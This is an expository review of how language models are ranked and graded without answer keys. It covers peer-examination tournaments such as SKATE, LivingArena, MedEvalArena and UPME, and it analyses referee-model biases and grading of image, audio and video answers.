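In 2024 the debates changed the ranking only slightly. Its correlation with human votes was already 0.867 without debate and rose to 0.917 with it, which is equivalent to undoing three swaps of neighbouring models. With only nine models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.917 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.98. Counting how often the model with the worse first answer wins would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report this.

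Discussion among the judges raised the probability that two of them agree from 53 to 64 per cent. This rise is also hard to interpret, because judges who give way to the majority would produce it too.

When Chen and colleagues reran Auto-Arena in 2026 with ten newer models, the results no longer closely matched human votes. The published rankings imply a correlation of only 0.32 with Chatbot Arena. DeepSeek V4 Flash came second in the debates but ninth with human voters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came ninth in the debates but third with voters.

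One likely reason is that the newer models are much closer together. Their Chatbot Arena ratings span only 65 points, so voters would prefer the top model to the bottom one just 59 per cent of the time. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings in general match human preferences much less closely when the models perform similarly.

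### SKATE: running the program settles the answer

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, used a rule instead of a referee model to score answers. A model writes a short Python program, and the other models predict what it prints. Running the program gives the right answer. For example, a program that counts the letter "s" in "Mississippi" prints 4.

The setter also writes nine wrong answers. A question enters the game only if the program runs without errors, the wrong answers are all different, and the program is not too similar to the setter's earlier ones. A setter has three attempts per round to meet these conditions, and a game has 50 rounds. Every model answers every question, including its own.

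The questions are multiple choice. On each attempt, a model chooses from the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones, shown in random order. The program repeats the question until the standard error of the share of correct choices is about 0.05. For a share p after N attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), so a model that is right half the time needs about 100 attempts, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time needs about 36.

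On each question, the program then compares every pair of models. The model with the higher share of correct answers wins, but a difference below 0.05 counts as a draw. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4 was always right, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 90 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 45 per cent. Sonnet therefore beat Gemini, and both beat Haiku. The results go into TrueSkill, a rating system that, unlike basic Elo, tracks how uncertain each rating is.

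A setter gains rating points from a question that defeats its rivals only if it answers the question better than they do. The prompt, however, describes the reward as one point for each valid question and one for each correct answer, and it urges the setter to write puzzles that its rivals can't solve.

### Weak models can separate strong ones

In the full game, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 30.7, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (25.7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7), GPT-4o (24.1), Claude 3 Haiku (21.8) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (21.7). The order had a rank correlation of 0.92 with MMLU-Pro scores.

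Gould and colleagues also had only the four weakest models write questions, then gave those questions to the two Sonnet models. The questions clearly separated the two, and the ranking hardly changed when the Sonnets later set questions too. The experiment included only one pair of stronger models, and their ratings were far apart, so it doesn't show that weak models could separate two strong models of similar ability.

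The result is possible because a setter doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. A referee without an answer key may reject correct answers to questions it would have got wrong itself, a problem Dorner and colleagues analysed. Running the program avoids this.

A model can set hard questions without understanding them. Gould and colleagues define asking skill as 1 minus the other models' average share of correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was better at asking than at answering on this measure, yet it answered none of its own questions correctly more than 55 per cent of the time.

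The method has a narrow range so far. The questions would be trivial for any model that can run code, and predicting a program's output is only one kind of reasoning. The game also can't reveal a blind spot that all the setters share, because none of them would write a question that tests it.

### Do models write questions that favour themselves?

A question is self-favouring if the model that set it answers it better than its rivals do. In SKATE, such questions became clear once the researchers kept only those that the setter answered correctly more than 55 per cent of the time. This filter left Claude 3.5 Haiku with no questions. Of the other five models, four did best on their own questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close.

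The filter alone can produce this result. Suppose two equally good models each answer a random half of the questions correctly. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model got right, that model scores 100 per cent and the other about 50, even though nobody wrote the questions to suit the first model. The experiment shows that a setter gains an advantage by discarding questions it can't answer. To test whether models deliberately write questions that suit their strengths, an evaluator could instead keep the questions that a third model answers correctly.

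In a small test for Auto-Arena, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each write 30 mathematics questions. GPT-4 Turbo won 80 per cent of the debates on its own questions and 77 per cent on Haiku's, a difference of about one question. GPT-4 Turbo was also so much stronger that it would have won overall even if each model's questions had considerably favoured the model that wrote them.

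### One round of LivingArena

In LivingArena, which appeared in July 2026, one model questions another for ten rounds and can use what it has learned from earlier answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The questioner reads the opponent's earlier answers and marks, then writes a question, a reference answer and a way to verify it.
2. Three outside judges check the question and the reference answer. If any judge objects, they reject the question and the round ends.
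3. The opponent answers, seeing only the question.
4. The judges compare the answer with the reference, and the majority decides whether it is correct.

The questions come from six subject areas, such as mathematics, code and language. This is the scoring:

| Outcome | Questioner | Answerer | Change in the questioner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges reject the question | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Answer is correct | 0 | +1 | −1 |
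| Answer is wrong | +1 | 0 | +1 |

To encourage variety, the third success in the same subject earns only 0.5 points, and each later one earns 0.2. The last two rounds have no discount, so the questioner can target whichever weakness seems most promising.

The answerer also has a reason to be strategic, because its prompt includes a warning that the questioner will study its answers for weaknesses. Its instructions are to guess confidently and hide any uncertainty, so its accuracy doesn't measure whether it can identify which of its answers might be wrong.

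### Answering well and testing well

Chen and colleagues ran 3,600 rounds with ten models. Every pair played four games, each with ten rounds in each direction. The judges were Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2, which did not compete.

| Model | Questions rejected | Questions that defeated the opponent | Correct answers | Joint rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 23.1% | 98.6% | 1 |
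| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 20.0% | 97.4% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.6% | 17.2% | 96.0% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8% | 7.8% | 96.3% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.1% | 5.3% | 97.6% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0% | 4.4% | 91.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 8.6% | 84.7% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 3.3% | 88.1% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.2% | 6.7% | 66.6% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.8% | 3.1% | 64.7% | 10 |

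Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3 per cent of the questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0 per cent of the questions it wrote. DeepSeek V4 Flash was second-best at answering, but its questions rarely defeated other models.

Chen and colleagues read rejected questions and found calculations that contradicted the reference answer, and code whose output depended on a programming language version that the question didn't specify. Sometimes a model found a flaw while checking its question and corrected the reasoning, but submitted the question unchanged. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal these failures to write and check questions carefully.

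The judges may reject some sound questions by mistake. They are told to reject a question when in doubt, and an objection from any of the three judges is enough. If each judge independently objected to 5 per cent of sound questions, the panel would reject about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³).

The joint ranking combines both roles, but it penalises a rejected question no more than one the opponent answers correctly. The model with more total points wins the game, and either outcome reduces the questioner's lead by one point, as the last column of the scoring table shows. Apart from the discounts for repeated subjects, the winner is the model that defeats its opponent more often. Claude Opus 4.6 comes last as a questioner but still ranks sixth overall, ahead of Opus 4.7, because its opponents seldom defeated it.

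### Do the same weaknesses come back?

A single wrong answer may be a fluke or the result of an odd question. To check whether failures recurred, Chen and colleagues identified the subjects in which a model had failed during the first two games of each match-up, then looked at new questions in the last two. When a different questioner asked about one of those subjects, the model failed 18.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for subjects with no earlier failure. With the same questioner, the failure rates were 31.4 and 7.1 per cent.

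The failures therefore don't come only from one questioner's style, but they may reflect general weakness more than gaps in particular subjects. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each got about a third of their questions wrong and, judging by the accuracy figures, account for well over half of all the failures. A model that fails often in every subject would produce the same pattern as one with a specific weakness. Comparing each model's accuracy across subjects would separate the two explanations.

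Questioners reacted to their opponents' results. They stayed with the same subject 20.2 per cent of the time after defeating an opponent, compared with 4.0 per cent after a correct answer.

### Why does LivingArena rank models so differently?

LivingArena's joint ranking has little in common with other rankings of the same models. The intervals here are rough calculations from the number of models:

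| Compared with | Models | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.406 | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.314 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Auto-Arena (2026 run) | 10 | −0.018 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues explain that MMLU-Pro measures answers to fixed questions, Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences, and Auto-Arena measures success in a debate, while LivingArena also tests whether a model can write good questions.

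If question-writing were the main cause, LivingArena's answering scores alone should agree better with the other rankings, but they agree less well. Ranking the models by correct answers gives a correlation of about 0.16 with Chatbot Arena and 0.03 with MMLU-Pro. These figures are as uncertain as those in the table, but they don't support that part of the explanation.

The comparison with Auto-Arena supports the general point about different aims. Auto-Arena's ranking agreed moderately with LivingArena's on debates for which the judges had a reference answer, with a correlation of 0.552. The correlation fell to −0.236 on the other debates, where the judges had to decide which side they preferred.

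The small number of models weakens every comparison here. With ten models, a correlation of 0.406 is compatible with no relationship or a strong one. Chance variation between tournaments is a less likely explanation for that figure. Rankings correlated with those from the matching standard tournaments at 0.976 when Chen and colleagues balanced the subjects, and at 0.964 when they gave questioners less strategic advice.

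Reasoning settings differed too. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the minimum, while most of the others used a high setting. This probably explains much of the two models' poor accuracy, so their ranks are weak evidence of what they can do with more reasoning. The settings don't explain the low correlation with Chatbot Arena, because human voters also put both models near the bottom, and without them the correlation would fall to about −0.07. Half of the disagreement comes from the two Claude Opus models, which voters rank first and second and LivingArena ranks sixth and seventh.

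The judges may also make mistakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no experts have systematically audited them. If all three judges accept a question with a wrong reference answer, a model that answers correctly loses the round. Such errors were probably rare in the other nine models' questions, because GPT-5.5 matched the reference on 98.6 per cent of them. At most 1.4 per cent had a wrong reference, unless GPT-5.5 made the same mistakes as the questioner and the judges. No similar check exists for the questions GPT-5.5 wrote, and its first place depends heavily on those.

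### MedEvalArena: writing medical exam questions

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between answering and testing in medicine. In its benchmark, MedEvalArena, six models wrote very difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams doctors take to qualify in a specialty. The method is less adversarial than LivingArena's, because a model gets no credit when another model fails its question.

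The same six models judged the questions. A question passed if at least four of them found it logically sound and at least four rated its medical accuracy 3 or higher out of 5. Each model wrote questions until 50 had passed, and then all six answered all 300.

| Model | Questions that passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
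| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 88.3% |

The answering scores were so close that the differences could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The pass rates separated the models much more clearly, and in a different order. DeepSeek V3.2 came third at answering, but fewer than half of its questions passed.

Five physicians answered a sample of 90 accepted questions and flagged 17 as possibly wrong or illogical. Another physician, who could consult a medical AI search tool, upheld the original answer to all 17. This is good evidence that the accepted questions were mostly sound.

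No physician systematically reviewed the rejected questions, so a low pass rate could partly reflect the judges' limits. Claude Opus 4.5 was 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top accuracy rating if it had answered that question correctly. Among the 79 questions that all six judges gave the top rating, the models were right 98.3 per cent of the time. A panel like this may therefore reject some valid questions because its members find them too hard, and those are the questions an evaluator most wants to keep.

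Prem and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured questions from their own model family. The estimated advantage ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### What does a win mean?

A win in Auto-Arena means that most of a committee preferred one side of a debate. The winner may know more or may explain and criticise more persuasively, and the debate alone doesn't separate these abilities.

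In SKATE, a model wins by predicting a program's output more reliably than its rival. The result is objective, but it measures a narrow skill, and a model can improve its rating by setting puzzles that happen to suit it.

A win in LivingArena means that a model caused more failures than it suffered, according to the three judges. Answering accuracy is more useful for choosing a model to solve problems. For choosing one to write tests, the more useful measures are how many of its questions are valid and how many expose a real mistake. MedEvalArena has no head-to-head winner, and its pass rates measure how often a model writes a question that a panel of its rivals and itself accepts.

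## How are answers about images, audio and video graded?

Models usually answer questions about images, audio and video in text, so evaluators can use the same rules and referees as for other text answers. But without an answer key, the referee has to perceive the image or recording correctly to grade reliably, because a fluent answer may describe something that isn't there. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates two reasons a referee may accept such an answer. The referee may misperceive the image, or it may describe the image correctly when asked directly but fail to use that information when grading.

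### Rules that depend on the prompt

When a benchmark has an answer key, a rule can grade a model's answer by comparing its text with the key, without using the image. The score then depends on whether the model writes its answer in the form the rule expects. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, present OmniEvaluator, software that runs more than a thousand text, image, audio and video benchmarks through one interface. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, with two widely used evaluation toolkits and two kinds of prompt. One is the benchmark's own prompt, which requires a fixed format, such as a single word or phrase, and the other is a uniform prompt that is the same for every benchmark and sets no format.

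They also trained a small referee, OmniEval Verifier, which reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then writes a short explanation and a verdict. These are some of the scores from the rules and the verifier:

| Benchmark | Toolkit | Prompt | Rule | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | lmms-eval | Own | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| POPE | lmms-eval | Uniform | 0.0 | 87.1 |
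| GQA (short questions about photographs) | VLMEvalKit | Own | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| GQA | VLMEvalKit | Uniform | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | lmms-eval | Uniform | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| OCRBench | VLMEvalKit | Uniform | 25.2 | 84.8 |
| MMStar (multiple choice) | lmms-eval | Own | 62.7 | 61.5 |
| MMStar | lmms-eval | Uniform | 47.9 | 48.0 |

A model writes different text in reply to a different prompt, so the 88-point fall on POPE can't literally be a change in the score of the same outputs, as Lee and colleagues describe it. But the verifier's scores suggest that the model was right almost as often as before and that the rule could no longer recognise its answers. On OCRBench, changing only the toolkit moved the rule's score by 58 points.

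On MMStar, by contrast, the scores from the rule and the verifier both fell to 48, so the model's answers probably did get worse with that combination of toolkit and prompt.

The verifier's scores are more stable, but they aren't always more accurate. On GQA with the benchmark's own prompt, it gave a score 7 points lower than the rule did, and some of the answers it rejected were probably correct. On 1,566 answers that people had checked, it was right 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a good result for a model with 0.6 billion parameters that can run without a graphics processor. But it doesn't receive the image or recording, so it can't check an answer that has no reference.

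### Transcripts and translations

The usual rule for grading speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. A referee that accepts or rejects whole transcripts can rank models differently. On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had a lower word error rate than the 3B version (2.3 against 2.6 per cent), but the referee accepted fewer of the 7B version's transcripts (63.5 against 71.2 per cent).

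Both results can be right, because a model that makes most of its mistakes in a few recordings can have more wrong words overall and still produce more perfect transcripts. If errors were spread randomly, an error rate of 2.3 per cent would leave about 63 per cent of 20-word transcripts without a mistake (0.977²⁰). The verifier's errors may also explain some of the difference.

For speech translation from English to Chinese, three models each had a BLEU score of 0.0, while the verifier accepted 35 to 37 per cent of their translations. The scores were probably zero because the BLEU calculation split the text at spaces, which Chinese doesn't use between words, and so found no matching sequences of words.

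### One test, scored with and without reasons

A referee that gives only a "true" or "false" verdict on an image can be right by luck. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores its benchmark, ViVerBench, in two ways. The benchmark has 3,594 questions about whether an image is right, for example whether it matches a description, marks the correct object or shows a valid route through a maze. The correct verdict is "true" for half the questions and "false" for the rest, and the benchmark includes an explanation of what is wrong in each "false" case.

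The first score is the share of correct verdicts:

verdict score = correct verdicts / all questions

The second also requires a correct reason whenever the right verdict is "false":

verdict-and-reason score = (correct "true" verdicts + correct "false" verdicts with the right reason) / all questions

A rule can calculate the first score. For the second, GPT-4.1 compares the model's explanation with the stored one. These are the results in per cent:

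| Model | Verdict alone | Verdict and reason | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 68.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 5.1 |
| Seed 1.5-VL | 73.1 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 57.8 | 6.7 |

Half the questions have the answer "false", so a drop of 6 points means that Gemini gave the right verdict for the wrong reason on about 12 per cent of those questions. The drop was much larger on mazes, where GPT-5 fell from 50.7 to 31.7 per cent. Its verdicts on mazes were no better than guesses, and many of the correct ones came with a wrong explanation.

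Seed 1.5-VL moved from fourth place to first, but the top four models are within one point of each other on the second score. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, so we can't tell which is best. The second score also includes the referee model's errors. o1's score for recognising objects rose from 64.7 to 67.0 per cent under the stricter rule, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers.

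People gave the right verdict on 93.2 per cent of all questions, but they did worse than several models on one task, checking mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. On that task, people scored 70.6 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 92.2 per cent.

### How well do referees compare answers about images?

Several benchmarks test whether a referee picks the better of two answers or images. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which includes generated images, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, report accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent for the best model and over 90 per cent for people. *MJ1* (2026) gives 70 to 76 per cent for leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about 64 per cent for the best open models. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes one benchmark for generated video, VideoGen-RewardBench, which covers picture quality,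 motion and how well the video matches its prompt.

One overall figure doesn't show what kinds of mistake a referee makes. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built M-JudgeBench from 3,712 pairs of answers in ten groups. Some pairs contain a right and a wrong answer. In others, both final answers are right, but one has a mistake in its reasoning that the researchers had a model insert. The table shows how often four referees chose the better answer, in per cent:

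| Better answer against worse answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (thinking) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong, both short, same author | 73.6 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 |
| Right against wrong, both short, different authors | 87.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Short and right against long and wrong | 61.2 | 47.4 | 33.5 | 76.9 |
| Long and right against short and wrong | 74.5 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 40.3 |
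| Bare right answer against wrong reasoning | 23.3 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Sound reasoning against a visual mistake | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 89.1 |
| All ten groups | 64.8 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards long reasoning and Qwen3-VL 4B towards short. All four referees did well on inserted visual mistakes, but those questions were easy because the researchers had chosen ones that several models consistently answered correctly.

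The worst results, on bare answers, may reflect the judges' own mistakes on the questions rather than an extreme preference for length. These pairs come from questions that every answer-writing model got wrong, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, so each of these two may have chosen the wrong reasoning because it made the same mistake. The published figures imply about 960 such pairs, a quarter of the benchmark. Without them, Gemini's overall accuracy would be about 79 per cent.

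### Does the referee use the image?

A simple way to test whether a referee model relies on the image is to remove it and see whether the referee gets worse. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o's choices matched people's on 66.5 per cent of pairs in one benchmark with the image and 65.5 per cent without it. In a second benchmark, the figures were 61.1 and 57.9 per cent.

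The first benchmark is part of the problem. In 68 per cent of its pairs, people preferred the answer with more explanation and detail. A program that always chose that answer would beat GPT-4o without looking at anything else. When the researchers balanced these pairs with ones in which people preferred the less detailed answer, the referees' accuracy fell to about 55 per cent.

In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The referee chose the invented name, even though its own answer to the question had been that the name was not visible. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points higher when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong. With answers of equal length, the gap fell to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of the preference for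 more informative answers.

The paper's remedy, BIRCH, has the referee first correct the answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This raised performance by up to 9.8 per cent. BIRCH can't help much when the referee misreads the image, because the corrected version will contain the same mistake. Referees can also be trained to judge better. Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter referee to reason before choosing, and it beat GPT-4o by 9.9 per cent on VL-RewardBench.

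Khanbayov and Kurban used a more direct test of whether the image affects the verdict. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40 and a piece of reasoning says 60. They edit the bar to 60, leave the text alone, and check whether the referee changes its verdict:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

A referee may score low because it ignores the image, or because it read the original correctly and missed the edit. The researchers therefore recommend a second test of how often the referee rates correct reasoning above false reasoning on the original image. If the correct and false reasoning are equally plausible as text, a referee that ignores the image can't be right more than half the time.

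On one set of 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision had a grounding score of 0 but preferred the correct reasoning every time, so rejecting it for its grounding score would have been a mistake, at least on that small set. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall results of the nine referees, averaging 0.70 for grounding and 0.87 for preferring the correct reasoning.

An image can also influence a verdict when it shouldn't. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) adds an unnecessary image to a text question and compares its effect with that of a blank image, to separate the effect of the image's content from the effect of including any image.

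### UPME: peer examination with images

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *UPME*, extended peer examination to images. People supply only the images. In each round, the program picks one model as reviewer and two as candidates. The reviewer looks at an image and writes a question about it, both candidates answer, and the reviewer compares their answers. Each answer's score has three parts:

- Correctness: 1 for the more correct answer, 0 for the other, and 0.5 each for a tie.
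- Visual reasoning: the reviewer judges how well each answer describes the image, locates objects, explains how they relate and reasons about them.
- Image-text similarity: CLIP, a separate model, turns the image and the answer into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The program splits long answers into overlapping pieces and averages the results.

The parts combine as follows:

answer score = 0.4 × correctness + 0.4 × visual reasoning + 0.2 × similarity

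Suppose only the first candidate is correct, the two tie on visual reasoning with 0.5 each, and their similarities are 0.30 and 0.25. The first candidate then scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.66 and the second 0 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. As in PiCO, a model's total is a weighted sum, and the algorithm adjusts each reviewer's weight to match its own score.

CLIP measures how well the text fits the image overall. It doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, so it is a partial check on answers that describe things not in the picture. But an answer can describe the image well and still get the question wrong.

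The researchers ranked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 25 images and 1,500 judgements. They compared the scores with the models' results on two benchmarks, MMStar and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Method | MMStar | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as the only reviewer | 0.878 | 0.617 |
| Plain peer review, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.463 |
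| PRD | 0.838 | 0.636 |
| UPME, correctness only | 0.854 | 0.713 |
| UPME, visual reasoning only | 0.873 | 0.701 |
| UPME, similarity only | 0.785 | 0.548 |
| UPME, visual reasoning and similarity | 0.903 | 0.775 |
| UPME, all three parts | 0.944 | 0.814 |

Plain peer review did worse than GPT-4o alone because some reviewers were very poor. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.095 with the MMStar results and −0.145 with the ScienceQA results. Each of the three parts of the UPME score helped, but the comparisons don't fully isolate their effects. Even the version with correctness alone seems to differ from plain peer review in its weights and in who wrote the questions.

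### What did UPME's correlations measure?

The paper's "human" standard is each model's accuracy on a benchmark with human-written questions and answers. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so the paper validated its peer method, UPME, against a rule-based metric. The correlation is evidence that UPME can approximate such a benchmark's ranking of models without a human-written answer key, but not that it measures anything the benchmark misses.

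With only six models, the correlations are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.944, and −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.725. Changing the weights from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 hardly affected the Pearson correlation but lowered the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.72. An evaluator without an answer key could not tell which weights to prefer.

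In a separate check, five human annotators spent 170 hours on a sample of the judgements. They agreed with 95.9 per cent of UPME's verdicts on MMStar and 87.4 per cent on ScienceQA, compared with 71.1 and 68.2 per cent for plain peer review. The annotators knew the verdict in one task but not in another. The paper also reports lower figures of 89.8 and 82.6 per cent, which seem to come from the blind task and are probably the fairer measure.

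### VideoAutoArena: simulated users ask about videos

Human votes are especially scarce for video because voters have to watch the video before voting. One public video arena collected only 256 votes for 11 models in about six months. *VideoAutoArena* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced human voters with models.

For each of 2,881 videos, a model invents three kinds of user: one whose background is closely related to the video, one with a looser connection and one who came across it by chance. It then writes a question for each. Two randomly chosen models answer, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. The results go into a Bradley-Terry rating.

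To make the questions harder, another model looks for faults in both answers, and the simulated user writes a new question that targets them. The program keeps the new question only if a model rates it as more complex than the last. Unlike in LivingArena, the competitors don't write the questions, so none of them can gain by writing trick questions.

After 12,479 comparisons among 11 models, GPT-4o came first with a rating of 1506, followed by GPT-4o mini with 1323 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1187. The best open model, Aria, was rated 1120. The harder questions lowered the ratings of every open model except Aria and raised those of every commercial model except GPT-4o.

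GPT-4o was therefore both the judge and the winner. On about 300 comparisons, it agreed with human annotators 87.3 per cent of the time, and adding other models' votes didn't improve on this. Its lead of 182 points over GPT-4o mini corresponds to winning 74 per cent of the comparisons between them. If it had made errors at the same average rate in these comparisons, and all of them had favoured itself, it would still have won about 61 per cent, so its first place is probably correct, though its lead may be overstated.

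The referee also received only part of each video. Its input was subtitles and 128 still frames, twice as many frames as the competitors received. In an hour-long video, that is one frame every 28 seconds, so the referee can't check claims about what happened between frames.

### When sound and picture disagree

A newer test, *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems by storing a reference answer. Its roughly 3,400 questions combine video, audio, images and text. Some spread the necessary information across several media, and others include a deliberate contradiction. In one type, a video shows what caused an event while a voice confidently names a different cause, and the model has to answer from the video.

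An exact-match rule is applied first, and Qwen3-Omni then acts as referee for the answers that the rule rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 88.6 per cent for people. Qwen3-Omni, the best open model in the test, answered only 44.0 per cent correctly. Having a reference answer makes grading much easier for Qwen3-Omni, but it would be a poor choice for grading the same answers without one.
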